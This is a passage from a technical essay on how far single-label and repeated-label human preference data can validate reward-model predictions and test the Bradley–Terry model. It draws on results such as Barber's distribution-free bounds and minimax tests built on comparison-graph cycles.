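$$(q-p)^2 = q^2 - 2qp + p^2$$

Single labels give no unbiased estimate of *p*², but this term is the same in both reward models' squared errors and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The difference is linear in *p*, so the labels can show which model is closer to the choice probabilities on average, but not how large either model's error is. Predicting 0.7 everywhere has an average squared error of 0 if every pair has *p* = 0.7 and of 0.21 if every pair is unanimous. The comparison also requires that neither model used the pair's own label to make its prediction. Chen and Lei show that when an estimate of *p* depends on the pair's own data, their unbiased measure of its error needs at least two observations per unit.

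### Comparing two populations

A developer might want to know whether experts and crowdworkers have the same preferences, or whether preferences changed between two years. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2020) studies when comparison data can answer such questions. In its setup, two populations compare the same *d* items, and each population has a table of choice probabilities with one entry for each pair of items. A test has to decide whether the two tables are identical or whether the root-mean-square difference between their entries is at least ε.

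They judge a test by the sum of two worst-case error rates: how often it reports a difference between identical tables and how often it misses a real difference. A test that ignores the data and tosses a coin has a sum of 1. They state in Proposition 4 that if each population compares each pair at most once, and the tables can contain any probabilities, the sum is at least 1/2 for every test and every ε up to 1/2.

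The proof builds two cases whose data have the same distribution. The first population splits evenly on every pair in both cases. In one case, the second population does too, so the tables are identical. In the other, the second population is unanimous about every pair, and a separate fair coin toss for each pair decides in advance which item it prefers. The tables then differ by 0.5 in every entry. But with one comparison per pair, the second population's labels are fair coin tosses in both cases. Any test's two error rates therefore add up to at least 1, so no test can distinguish the cases better than random guessing. More generally, replacing each probability *p* in any table with a random draw that is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise does not change the distribution of single labels.

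The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers is ambiguous in this way. It could arise if the two groups had the same choice probabilities, with about three-quarters of each group favoring the same response in every pair, or if each group was unanimous on every pair and the two groups disagreed on 37% of them.

The obstacle disappears when each population compares every pair at least twice. For this case, Rastogi and colleagues give a test that makes essentially no assumptions about the tables. It keeps the sum of the two error rates to at most 1/3 if ε² is at least a constant divided by *kd*, where *k* is the number of comparisons per pair. The test can therefore detect smaller differences when there are more items.

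The impossibility also depends on allowing any table of probabilities. If the probabilities must come from item scores through a known link function, the unanimous table from the proof is ruled out. Because that table's preferences are set by coin tosses, about a quarter of all triples form cycles, in which the population always prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. No set of scores can produce a cycle. For score-based models, Rastogi and colleagues prove only a much weaker limit, which shrinks as the number of items grows.

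Proposition 4 is about whether two populations have the same choice probabilities, not whether one population follows the Bradley–Terry model. The second question is different because many tables satisfy the model, and its answer depends on which responses people compared with each other.

### When visible features separate the prompts

The world of unanimous pairs may seem contrived, because when A's response wins on some prompts and loses on others, there is usually a reason, which may be visible. If A is better at code and B at poetry, for example, sorting the labels by subject would show A winning every code comparison and losing every poetry comparison. Nobody would then mistake the 70% for a choice probability that applies to each prompt.

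Dwork and colleagues agree that if two groups are easy to identify, one can potentially approximate the true probabilities closely. They also consider groups that no efficient procedure can tell apart much better than by guessing. In that case, the best feasible prediction for everyone is the overall average, and no efficient test of the outcomes would contradict it. Something similar could happen with ordinary prompts. Suppose that A's answers contain an arithmetic mistake on 30% of prompts, and that annotators check every answer with a calculator. The annotators would agree about every pair, but a reward model that could not do the arithmetic would give A a 70% chance of being preferred in each one.

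If every pair has *p* = 0.7, no model can predict more than 70% of new labels correctly in the long run. A model that does better by separating the prompts therefore shows that *p* is not 0.7 for every pair. If a model stays at 70%, we can't tell whether people really split 70/30 on each pair or a better model could have told the prompts apart.

Features often separate the prompts only partly. In the cooking and law example, A's 50% on legal questions could mean that people split evenly on each one, or that they unanimously prefer A on half of them. Sorting the legal questions by topic gives smaller groups with the same ambiguity. Further sorting eventually leaves one prompt with one label in each group. Dwork and colleagues describe this problem for predictions about people. If a model uses only a few coarse facts about each person, its probability can mean the fraction of people sharing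 those facts who had the outcome. With detailed enough records, everyone is unique and there is no such fraction. Prompts and responses resemble the detailed records, since almost every text is new.

An assumption about how *p* varies with the features can supply information that a single label lacks. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a finite mixture of logistic regression models* (2018) deals with data that mix several logistic curves, each relating features to the probability of a yes. If the curves are flat, separating them requires repeated yes-or-no observations of each unit, and three per unit are enough for a mixture of two. One observation per unit may be enough if each curve has a clear enough pattern.

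Suppose that on half the prompts people almost always choose the longer response once the difference in length is large, while on the other half they ignore length and split evenly. The longer response's win rate would then level off near 75%. A single logistic curve that rises with the difference in length has to approach 100%, so if we assume that each kind of prompt follows its own logistic curve, we can conclude that there are at least two kinds. Without that assumption, the same win rate could also arise if people split 75/25 on every prompt where the difference in length is large.

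Reward models also rely on an assumption about how scores vary with the text. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores can be meaningfully compared only across items or features that similar training comparisons connect. If annotators compare poems with poems and code with code but never a poem with code, the data give no basis for scoring one above the other. When a reward model predicts a 70% chance that an annotator will prefer one response in a new pair, that number comes from labels on other pairs and from how the network generalizes between them. A single label on the new pair would be only weak evidence against the prediction, since either choice is plausible at 70%.

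## Whether more unique pairs can replace repeated labels

A developer who cannot afford repeated labels can collect more unique pairs instead. A reward model trained on 100,000 pairs with one label each may well predict choice probabilities accurately, but it is harder to show from those labels that its predictions are accurate, for example by putting a reliable margin of error around a predicted 70%.

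### Pairs that never repeat

Statisticians call an interval distribution-free if its guarantee holds whatever process produces the data. Here, a method receives *n* labeled pairs and one new pair, and returns an interval for the new pair's choice probability *p*. For a 90% distribution-free method, this interval must contain *p* at least 90% of the time, however choice probabilities depend on the text. The method may assume only that all the pairs, including the new one, are independent draws from the same source. The 90% is an average over new pairs, so a method could meet the guarantee even if its intervals missed *p* for every poem, provided poems made up less than a tenth of the pairs.

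Even this modest guarantee rules out precise intervals. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) studies inputs that never repeat exactly. Any 90% distribution-free interval for such inputs must also contain the new pair's label (1 for response A, 0 for response B) at least 90% of the time. An interval from 0.65 to 0.75 contains neither 0 nor 1, so the intervals must reach 0 or 1 at least 90% of the time, even if *p* is 0.7 for every pair and the developer has a billion labels.

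The proof builds on the same idea as the two worlds with identical labels:

1. Draw a very long list of pairs from the real source. For each pair, toss a coin weighted by its choice probability to fix a permanent winner. People in this invented world are unanimous about every pair on the list.
2. Sample the *n* labeled pairs and the new pair from the list. Unless some pair comes up twice, the data look exactly like data from the real source. With *K* pairs on the list, the chance of any repeat is at most *n*²/*K*, which is 1 in 100,000 for 100,000 labels and a list of 10¹⁵ pairs.
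3. A distribution-free method has to work in the invented world too. The new pair's choice probability there is 0 or 1, the same as its label, so the interval must contain the label at least 90% of the time.
4. The method cannot tell which world its data came from, so its intervals must contain the label about as often in the real one. Making the list longer removes the remaining difference.

The argument works for any random permanent values that average to the pair's true choice probability, not just 0 and 1, and a good choice of values gives a minimum length for the interval. Suppose every pair has *p* = 0.5, and give each pair on the list a permanent value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The interval must contain the new pair's value at least 90% of the time. The chance that a uniformly drawn value lands in an interval between 0 and 1 equals the interval's length, so the average length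 must be at least 0.9.

If every pair has *p* = 0.7, let the value be 1 with probability 0.4 and evenly spread otherwise, which averages 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Even an interval that always contains 1 must then satisfy

$$0.4 + 0.6 \times \text{average length} \ge 0.9$$

so the average length is at least 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. The sample size does not appear in either calculation. In general, Barber finds a minimum of 1 − 0.1/(2*t*) for a 90% interval, where *t* is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p* and is at least 0.1. The minimum falls to 0.5 when every pair has *p* = 0.9, and to zero when people are unanimous.

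A method can reach these minimums, but not in a useful way. At *p* = 0.5, it can ignore the labels and return the whole range from 0 to 1 nine times in ten and an empty interval otherwise. Intervals can be short when people nearly agree on each pair and a model can predict which response they prefer. The labels can therefore support a claim that people nearly all agree, but not a claim that they split 70/30.

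The same limitation applies to a margin of error for a whole reward model. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) considers a method that reports an upper bound on the average absolute error of a model's predicted probabilities. If the bound must be valid 90% of the time for every possible source, then at least 90% of the time it cannot be smaller than the average of *p*(1 − *p*). A reward model that correctly predicted 0.7 for every pair would have no error, but the reported bound would usually have to be 0.21 or more.

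### Pairs that can repeat by chance

Barber's theorems assume that exact repeats never happen. But there are only finitely many text responses of a given length, so a large enough dataset would eventually contain the same pair twice. *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) works out how large the dataset has to be.

The answer depends on the effective number of distinct inputs, *M*, which is the smallest number of inputs that together account for most of the probability. Rare inputs hardly affect it. If *M* is much larger than *n*², distribution-free intervals cannot shrink toward zero length. If *M* is much smaller than *n*², they can, and the best possible length scales as

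$$\frac{M^{1/4}}{n^{1/2}}$$

The threshold of *n*² comes from how often two labels fall on the same pair by chance. We can choose two of *n* labels in about *n*²/2 ways, and if *M* pairs are equally likely, any two labels fall on the same pair with probability 1/*M*. The expected number of repeats is therefore about *n*²/(2*M*), or 5 billion divided by *M* for 100,000 labels.

No count of the possible response pairs is available, so the table shows results for different numbers of equally likely responses per prompt, assuming a million equally likely prompts.

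| Responses per prompt | Possible pairs, *M* | Expected repeats among 100,000 labels | *M*^(1/4)/*n*^(1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 million | 5,000 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 105 million | 48 | 0.32 |
| 142 | 10 billion | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 500 billion | 0.01 | 2.7 |

A response with 40 places where the language model could use either of two words has more than a trillion versions. Even a dataset with 1,000 responses per prompt will therefore probably contain essentially no repeats, unless the developer shows the same few responses again and again.

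When some pairs have repeated labels, Lee and Barber use them to check a set of predictions, which could come from a reward model trained on other labels. For a pair with two labels, their method subtracts the prediction from each label (1 for A, 0 for B) and multiplies the two differences. If the prediction is 0.7, two labels for A give 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, two for B give 0.49, and one of each gives −0.21. On average, these products equal the mean squared error between the predictions and the true choice probabilities, which single labels cannot reveal. If the prediction is 0.7 for every pair, this error is 0 when every pair has *p* = 0.7, and 0.21 when people are unanimous on each pair and 70% of pairs favor A.

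Because pairs repeat by chance, the error on repeated pairs also indicates the error on pairs that never appear in the data. Intervals can therefore shrink even when *M* is much larger than *n*, so that most possible pairs have no label.

This also explains the rate. An average over *R* repeats has a random error of about 1/√*R*. The average estimates a squared error, so taking its square root gives an uncertainty of about *R*^(−1/4). Substituting *n*²/(2*M*) for *R* gives *M*^(1/4)/*n*^(1/2), up to a constant. Four times as many labels produce sixteen times as many repeats and halve the length. The method reaches this rate only if the predictions are already accurate, because any error in them adds to the length.

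The last column of the table is a rate, not the width of an interval. The theorem's lower bound multiplies this rate by a constant that is at most about 0.07 for 90% intervals, even when every pair has *p* = 0.5. In the first row, the bound so obtained rules out only average lengths below 0.01. Lee and Barber's explicit formula, applied to the same row, gives a margin of more than 10 on either side of the prediction, even if the predictions are perfect, so the interval covers the whole range of probabilities from 0 to 1. Lee and Barber leave a practical version of their method to future work.

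Knowing more about the prompts and responses does not change the lower bound, even if the developer knows exactly how likely each pair is to be sampled, because the uncertainty is about the labels. The developer can reduce that uncertainty by asking for a second label on the same pair. Showing 5,000 already labeled pairs to a second annotator gives 5,000 repeats. With 500 billion possible pairs, getting that many by chance would take about 71 million labels.

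### Neighbors in place of repeats

These theorems allow for cases that few people would take seriously, such as the one in Barber's proof, where separate coin tosses can give two almost identical pairs opposite unanimous winners. Real preferences are surely more orderly. Replacing "big" with "large" in a response will rarely change how many people prefer it, so a label on the edited pair is almost as good as a second label on the original. If similar pairs have similar choice probabilities, a developer with many unique pairs already has something close to repeated labels.

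How closely the win rate in a group of similar pairs matches one pair's choice probability depends on how much the probabilities vary within the group. For 1,000 labels in a group that the developer defined in advance, a standard interval given by Angelopoulos and colleagues puts the group's average choice probability within 3.9 percentage points of the observed win rate, with 90% confidence and no assumption about smoothness. If we also assume, without support from the labels, that no pair is more than 5 points from the group's average, then each pair's own probability is within 8.9 points of the win rate. *Tight Distribution-Free Confidence Intervals for Local Quantile Regression* (2023) traces the general difficulty to the second source of error, the bias that comes from using an estimated curve in place of the true value at a point.

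Narrower groups reduce the bias but contain fewer labels, which increases the sampling error. As the dataset grows, a developer can narrow the groups while still adding labels to each, so both errors can approach zero and unique pairs can, in principle, replace repeated labels.

### A convergence theorem for reward models

Sun and colleagues prove such a result for neural-network reward models. They assume that a fixed, known function turns each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of *d* numbers between 0 and 1, and that the true score depends only on this embedding. They also assume that the Bradley–Terry formula gives the true choice probabilities.

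The true score must be a Hölder-smooth function of the embedding, with smoothness level β. At β = 1, this roughly means a small change in the embedding can change the score by at most a fixed multiple of that change. At β = 2, the slope cannot change abruptly either. Another condition limits how often choice probabilities come close to 0 or 1. The chance that a probability is below *t* must be at most a constant times *t*^*a*, for some *a* between 0 and 1.

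The theorem measures error by the truncated Kullback–Leibler risk, *R*_B, which is the average extra log-loss with a cap of *B* on the logarithm of the ratio between the true and predicted probabilities. Without the cap, one confident mistake could make the average infinite. For a suitably sized network of depth *L*, and a large enough *n*,

$$R_B \le C\,B\,L\,\log^2(n)\,\phi_n, \qquad \phi_n \propto n^{-\frac{(1+a)\beta}{(1+a)\beta+d}}$$

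where *C* is an unspecified constant. The network's weights must be bounded and mostly zero, and training must get close to the lowest possible loss. Under these conditions the error goes to zero as *n* grows, although no pair ever receives a second label.

The size of the embedding largely determines how fast this happens. With β = 2 and *a* = 1, the exponent is −4/(4 + *d*). At 100,000 labels, the power of *n* in the bound is 0.04 for *d* = 10, 0.64 for *d* = 100, and 0.98 for *d* = 2,000, while the factor log²(*n*) is about 133. With 2,000 dimensions, log²(*n*) grows faster than the power of *n* shrinks at any sample size a developer could reach, so adding labels loosens the bound. The rate would be even slower if it depended on the embeddings of both responses together, but Sun and colleagues avoid this by scoring each response with the same network.

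The bound is too loose to give a developer with 100,000 labels and a large embedding a useful margin of error. The reward model could still be accurate, because text may vary in far fewer ways than the embedding has dimensions, and Barber notes that nearest-neighbor methods can converge at a rate set by the smaller number.

Converting probabilities into scores makes the errors larger. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a small error in *p* produces an error about 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) times as large in the score gap. The multiplier is 4 at *p* = 0.5 and about 101 at *p* = 0.99. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses with fairly close scores.

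A later theorem covers other link functions, including Thurstone's, but still requires the link to be known. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, bound the regret, which is the average true score lost by choosing the response that the reward model rates highest. Their bound also requires a Hölder-smooth score and weakens as the input dimension grows. It improves if preferences are clear, meaning that the best response to a prompt seldom has close to a 50% chance of beating another. Luo and colleagues prefer this assumption to conditions placed directly on the reward, which they call unverifiable. But clarity is a property of the choice probabilities, so nobody can check it directly with one label per pair either.

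### Why the labels cannot certify smoothness

Without further assumptions, a developer cannot use a test for smoothness to justify relying on the guarantee. Barber's proof shows why by constructing, from any smooth choice probabilities, very rough ones that produce practically the same single labels. A test that usually accepts the smooth probabilities will therefore accept the rough ones about as often.

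Labels can reveal some sharp differences in choice probability between similar pairs. Suppose that A wins 90% of 1,000 comparisons in which it recommends a 5 mg dose of a drug, and 20% of 1,000 otherwise similar comparisons in which it recommends 50 mg. The choice probability changes quickly with the dose, even if the embedding barely changes. But however finely the developer divides the pairs, a 70% win rate within a small neighborhood is as ambiguous as one across the whole dataset. A smooth reward model is not evidence that preferences are smooth, because a network that varies smoothly with the text would average over rough preferences.

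Statisticians met this problem long before reward models. *On adaptive inference and confidence bands* (Hoffmann and Nickl, 2011) studies the estimation of a probability density, the curve that describes how often a random quantity takes each value. Some estimators achieve the best possible rate on both smooth and rough curves without prior information about which kind the curve is. But a theorem by Mark Low shows that a confidence band, the margin of error around the estimate, cannot remain valid for all the rough curves and also shrink at the best rate for the smooth ones. An estimate can therefore be as accurate as the curve's smoothness allows even when there is no way to confirm this from the data.

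Hoffmann and Nickl show that such a band becomes possible if one excludes rough curves that lie too close to smooth ones. One must exclude at least those that no test could reliably distinguish from a smooth curve at the given sample size. *Testing the regularity of a smooth signal* (2013) finds a similar obstacle to testing how smooth a signal is, even without constructing a band. For preference data, one would have to assume that choice probabilities are either smooth or rough enough for the roughness to be detectable from single labels. This assumption may be reasonable, but it has to come from knowledge about people and text rather than from the labels.

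Collecting more data does not remove the need for this assumption. Hoffmann and Nickl also construct a band that eventually becomes valid for each fixed curve, smooth or rough, and shrinks at the right rate. But the sample size at which it becomes valid depends on the unknown curve, so they warn against relying on it at any particular sample size. The convergence theorem for reward models likewise applies only once *n* is large enough, and a developer with 100,000 single labels cannot tell from them whether 100,000 is enough.

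## When the Bradley–Terry model can be tested at all

Even a developer who knew every choice probability exactly might be unable to find a violation of the Bradley–Terry model. Whether a violation can exist depends on which responses people compare with each other.

### Responses that appear in only one pair

If people choose response A over response B 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula matches that rate when A scores 0.85 and B scores 0. If the true figure were 93%, the formula would match it with a score of 2.59 for A and 0 for B. For any choice probability *p* strictly between 0 and 1, the formula gives *p* when A's score exceeds B's by ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the log-odds of A over B.

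If neither response in a pair appears in another pair, we can set the gap between their scores without changing any other gap. A dataset of 100,000 such pairs has 200,000 scores to match 100,000 probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model can then fit any set of probabilities between 0 and 1, so no amount of data on these pairs could contradict it.

The same is true of any link function that is continuous, strictly increasing and runs from 0 to 1, because each probability then corresponds to exactly one score gap. Under Thurstone's Gaussian link, the gap for 70% is 0.52 instead of 0.85. Both links fit the probabilities perfectly with different scores, so even knowing the probabilities exactly would not show which link is right.

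Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data come close to this case. Each pair of replies has its own prompt, the conversation up to that turn, so replies from different turns have separate scores. A trained reward model cannot set the score gap within each pair freely, because one network computes all the scores from the text, but that restriction comes from the network, not the Bradley–Terry formula.

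### Loops in the comparison graph

In a comparison graph, each response is a point, and a line joins any two responses that people compared. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) describes two common kinds. In a complete graph, every item is compared with every other. When there are too many items for that, researchers usually assume a sparse graph that is still connected, meaning that a path of lines links any two points. Without a connected graph, the items can't all be ranked on one scale. Preference data don't form a connected graph, because people compare only responses to the same prompt. The graph has at least one separate piece for each prompt, and if no pairs share a response, every piece is a single line.

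A connected graph of comparisons is enough to rank the responses, but not to test the Bradley–Terry model. If people compare A with B, B with C, and C with D, the results rank all four responses. But Bradley–Terry scores can match any three probabilities, so these comparisons cannot contradict the model. We can set A's score to zero, choose B's score to match the first probability, and continue along the chain. This works for any tree (a connected graph without closed loops) because each new comparison adds a response whose score is still free.

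A closed loop removes that freedom. If people also compare A with C, the first two comparisons have already fixed the gap between them. Writing ℓ(A, B) for the log-odds of A over B, which equals *r*_A − *r*_B under the Bradley–Terry model, we get

$$\ell(A,B)+\ell(B,C)+\ell(C,A) = (r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A) = 0$$

Each score is added once and subtracted once, so the log-odds sum to zero around a loop of any length. Shirali and colleagues used the product form of this rule to show that pooling different annotators breaks the model. For another link function, the score gaps computed with that link sum to zero instead.

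The condition is also sufficient. If the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, we can give one response in each connected piece a score of zero and find the other scores by adding log-odds along any path from that response. Two paths to the same response form a loop, so they give the same score. The number of independent conditions is the number of lines, minus the number of responses, plus the number of connected pieces. It is zero for separate pairs and for trees, one for three responses compared in every pair, and 28 for nine responses compared in all 36 pairs.

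Pukdee and colleagues express the requirement through the data themselves. Let *P*(A ≻ B, *x*) be the probability that a record contains prompt *x* with A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one. Their Proposition 4.2 states that Bradley–Terry scores exist exactly when some positive function *h* satisfies

$$\frac{P(A \succ B,\, x)}{P(B \succ A,\, x)} = \frac{h(A,\, x)}{h(B,\, x)}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that people choose A over B equal *h*(A)/*h*(B), where *h* is *e* raised to the power of a response's score. This equation has to hold only for pairs that have some chance of appearing in the data. If each response has a single opponent, some *h* always satisfies the equation, so the model cannot be tested.

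They also show that the way developers build a dataset can guarantee the condition. A developer might draw the "chosen" response from a strong language model and, independently, the "rejected" one from a weak model. Suppose the strong model writes A 30% of the time and B 20% of the time, while the weak model writes A 10% of the time and B 20% of the time. Then A appears as chosen and B as rejected with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The reverse has probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so the odds are 3 to 1. Odds produced this way satisfy the condition around every loop, because each response's score is the logarithm of the strong model's probability of writing it divided by the weak model's. A perfect Bradley–Terry fit to these data would describe the two models' writing and provide no evidence about human judgment.

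### Three responses compared in every pair

The smallest loop has three responses. If people choose A over B and B over C 70% of the time each, the Bradley–Terry model implies that they choose A over C 84.5% of the time, while the Gaussian link implies 85.3%. Comparing A and C directly could therefore contradict either link or reveal larger departures from both.

*A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) studies one of the mildest conditions on choice probabilities. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models both imply this condition. Here they also imply that people choose A over C more than 70% of the time, because the score gap between A and C is larger than either of the other two gaps. The same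 holds under any strictly increasing link.

| People choose A over C | Fits the logistic link | Fits the Gaussian link | Fits at least one increasing link | Satisfies weak stochastic transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85.3% | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 84.5% | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 74.4% | no | no | yes | yes |
| 60% | no | no | no | yes |
| 40% | no | no | no | no |

Smaller departures from the Bradley–Terry model take more labels to detect. Suppose we know the two 70% figures exactly, and want a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling 84.5% from 85.3% then takes about 16,000 labels of A against C. If we have to estimate all three probabilities, the same test takes about 35,000 labels of each pair, or more than 100,000 in total.

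The links differ more at larger gaps. With a fourth response D, which loses to C 70% of the time, the logistic link implies that A beats D 92.7% of the time and the Gaussian link implies 94.2%. About 2,200 labels of A against D would be enough to distinguish the two, again assuming the other probabilities are known.

A difference in taste between annotators can be much easier to detect. The 74.4% in the table is the pooled figure from the earlier example, in which half the annotators liked detail and the other half did not care about length. Distinguishing it from 84.5% takes only about 115 labels comparing A with C. A few hundred labels per pair could therefore be enough to detect that pooling has made the Bradley–Terry model fail, but not to determine whether the noise is logistic or Gaussian.

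### Missing repeats and unshared responses

Preference data usually lack both repeated labels and shared responses. Collecting more labels of the same pairs fixes only the lack of repeats.

| | Each response in one pair | Responses shared, forming loops |
|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | Choice probabilities unknown, and the model would fit any of them | Systematic cycles can show, but some violations leave no trace |
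| Many labels per pair | Choice probabilities known, and the model fits them whatever they are | Choice probabilities known, and any violation among the compared pairs can show |

A developer who collected 1,000 labels for each of 1,000 pairs that share no responses would learn how divided people are about each pair. The developer could also check whether a trained reward model had predicted those divisions. But these labels could not test the Bradley–Terry formula, because some set of scores would reproduce every observed split.

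Even one label per pair can be informative about the Bradley–Terry model when pairs share responses. For example, 1,000 prompts might each have a blunt, a funny and a thorough answer, with a different annotator labeling each of the three pairs. The labels on a prompt form a cycle if blunt beats funny, funny beats thorough and thorough beats blunt, or if all three results are reversed.

Chance produces some cycles even when the Bradley–Terry model holds. If response A is chosen over B with probability 0.7, B over C with probability 0.7, and A over C with probability 0.845, then the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A has probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.155, or 7.6%. The reverse cycle has probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.845, also 7.6%. The two are equal because the log-odds sum to zero around the loop. This is true on every prompt, whatever the scores, so if the model holds, the whole dataset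 should contain about as many cycles in one direction as in the other.

If people instead chose blunt over funny, funny over thorough and thorough over blunt 60% of the time each, we would expect 216 cycles in one direction and 64 in the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, such a difference would almost never occur by chance. Yet each style would win half its comparisons overall, so a Bradley–Terry fit with one score per style would give all three the same score and predict 50% for every pair.

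This test works because the styles define the same two directions on every prompt. If half the prompts had cycles running one way and half the other, and no observable feature distinguished the two groups, the two counts would balance and the test would not detect the cycles.

Tests that use one label per pair cannot detect some violations of the Bradley–Terry model. For example, suppose a separate fair coin toss for each pair determines whether people choose the first response 90% or 10% of the time. When the pairs share several responses, these probabilities will usually violate the model badly. But the single labels are still distributed like fair coin tosses, as they would be if the model held with equal scores for all responses. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would therefore detect these violations only 5% of the time, averaged over the coin tosses that set the probabilities. Rastogi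 and colleagues used the same argument for two populations; here it is applied to one. A second label per pair would reveal the difference, since two annotators would agree on 82% of pairs, compared with 50% if all scores were equal.

Seshadri and Ugander (2020), in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice*, build their hardest cases in a similar way. They test the axiom behind the Bradley–Terry model that adding an option does not change the relative odds of choosing the existing ones. Their proof breaks the comparison structure into cycles and considers departures from the axiom that run in either direction around each cycle. These departures leave the totals used to fit the scores unchanged.

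A reliable test provably needs a number of choices at least proportional to √*d*, where *d* is the sum of the sizes of all the option sets being tested. For *n* responses compared in pairs, *d* is *n*(*n* − 1), so the minimum grows roughly in proportion to *n*. Randomly chosen pairs also begin to repeat at about this point, since *n* labels spread over about *n*²/2 pairs produce about one repeat on average. The minimum is far higher if the test has to cover sets of every size. With 20 responses, √*d* is about 20 for pairs and more than 3,200 for all sets of two or more. These figures show how the minimum grows, but they do not guarantee that this many choices would be enough for a reliable test.

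### Why one person's ranking contains no cycles

In InstructGPT's data, a contractor's ranking of nine responses cannot contain a preference cycle, because it puts all the responses in a single order. This is true even though the ranking's comparison graph has many loops, including one for each of its 84 triples.

The absence of cycles is therefore no evidence for the Bradley–Terry model, which predicts some cycles when labels are independent. In the triple with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.845, independent labels would form a cycle 15% of the time. Pairs derived from PRISM's slider ratings have the same limitation, because a participant's numerical ratings always rank the responses, apart from ties.

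Rankings can reveal a cycle if several people rank the same responses. Suppose a third of annotators rank A first, B second and C third, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Every ranking is consistent, but two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. A developer who collected only one ranking per prompt would not see the cycle.

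### Tests that look for cycles

In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) develop tests mainly for numerical outcomes, such as the margin by which one team beats another. They assume linear stochastic transitivity, meaning that the expected outcome of each comparison is the difference between two scores. Their basic test fits the scores by least squares, then measures how far each pair's average outcome is from the fitted difference. It squares these discrepancies, weights each by the number of times the pair was compared, and adds them up.

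Their Theorem 2.3 shows that the total is always zero when the comparison graph is a tree, so the test can never detect a poor fit. A connected graph with n items and m compared pairs has m − (n − 1) independent discrepancies. For 30 basketball teams that all play each other, this is 435 − 29 = 406.

Singh and Davidov applied the test to nine seasons of National Basketball Association games, and it rejected additive scores in every season. The p-value was 0.045 in 2023–24 and below 0.001 in the other eight. However, the teams in cycles changed a good deal between seasons. A team in a cycle one season had about a 51% chance of being in one the next, compared with 39% for other teams. They identified these teams from observed win rates, in which some cycles arise by chance, so the list of teams is weaker evidence than the overall rejection.

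When outcomes are numerical and each pair is compared only once, the data do not show how noisy the outcomes are, so a large discrepancy could come from noise or from a poor fit. Singh and Davidov's tests then need outside information, either the size of the noise or a list of the items that might form cycles. For yes-or-no labels, they only sketch a Bradley–Terry version of the tests, which compares each win rate with the fitted probability. They consider their methods for large, sparse graphs unsatisfactory for such labels and leave better tests to future work.

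A test may find no violation only because it has too little data. Toyoda therefore starts from the assumption that weak stochastic transitivity fails, so rejecting it is evidence of a consistent order. The test measures how strongly the labels contradict a cycle in each triple, then uses the weakest result. If A beats B in 14 of 20 labels, B beats C in 14 of 20 and A beats C in 17 of 20, the statistic is 6.6, above the 5% cutoff of 4.23. That cutoff is exact only for large numbers of labels per pair, and Toyoda's simulations used at least 100.

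Sixty labels can thus support the claim that people's choices put A, B and C in a consistent order, but more than 100,000 may be needed to tell a logistic link from a Gaussian one. The test requires repeated labels of every pair, and Toyoda leaves sparse comparison graphs to future work.

### A test for the Bradley–Terry model itself

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, test the full model using yes-or-no labels. Their main theorems assume *n* items and *k* labels for each compared pair. The test decides whether the choice probabilities follow some Bradley–Terry model exactly or differ from every such model by at least ε. When every pair is compared, this difference is roughly the root-mean-square difference between the true probabilities and those of the closest Bradley–Terry model. The critical threshold is the smallest ε at which some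 test can keep the sum of its two worst-case error rates at or below one half.

For complete graphs, they prove that this threshold is of order

$$\varepsilon_c \sim \frac{1}{\sqrt{nk}}$$

Quadrupling either the number of items or the number of labels per pair halves the smallest difference that the test can reliably detect, and no test can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Extra items help because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of scores, so each item adds many loops.

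The test needs at least two labels per pair because it relies on an unbiased estimate of *p*². If the first item wins *Z* of *k* labels, the estimate is

$$\frac{Z(Z-1)}{k(k-1)}$$

For 7 wins out of 10, this is 42/90, or about 0.47. The denominator is zero for a pair with only one label, so the test leaves such pairs out. If every pair in a dataset has one label, the test has no pairs left to sum over.

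The upper bound also covers some incomplete graphs. They must be well connected, with no large group of items having only a few links to the rest, and all items must have roughly similar numbers of opponents. The choice probabilities must also stay away from 0 and 1, and the method's estimated item strengths must not differ too widely. Complete graphs, sufficiently dense regular graphs (in which every item has the same number of opponents) and random graphs can all meet these conditions.

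The theorem also requires that the largest number of opponents be at least (log *n*)⁴, and that *k* be at least a multiple of log(*n*) divided by that number. With natural logarithms, a complete graph of 1,000 items is too small to meet the requirement on opponents. A weaker version needs only log *n* opponents, but its threshold is larger by a factor of (log *n*)^(1/4). The lower bound applies only to complete graphs.

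In preference data, *n* would be the number of responses to one prompt, since people do not compare responses across prompts. InstructGPT used four to nine responses per prompt, which is far too few for a theorem about large *n* to apply, even if the labels were independent and repeated.

*Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) extends the approach to other known link functions, including the Gaussian. Its test uses half of each pair's labels to estimate the scores and the other half to check them, so the main theorem requires at least four labels per pair. The guarantee still holds when the comparison graph is disconnected, so a developer could combine many prompts in one test.

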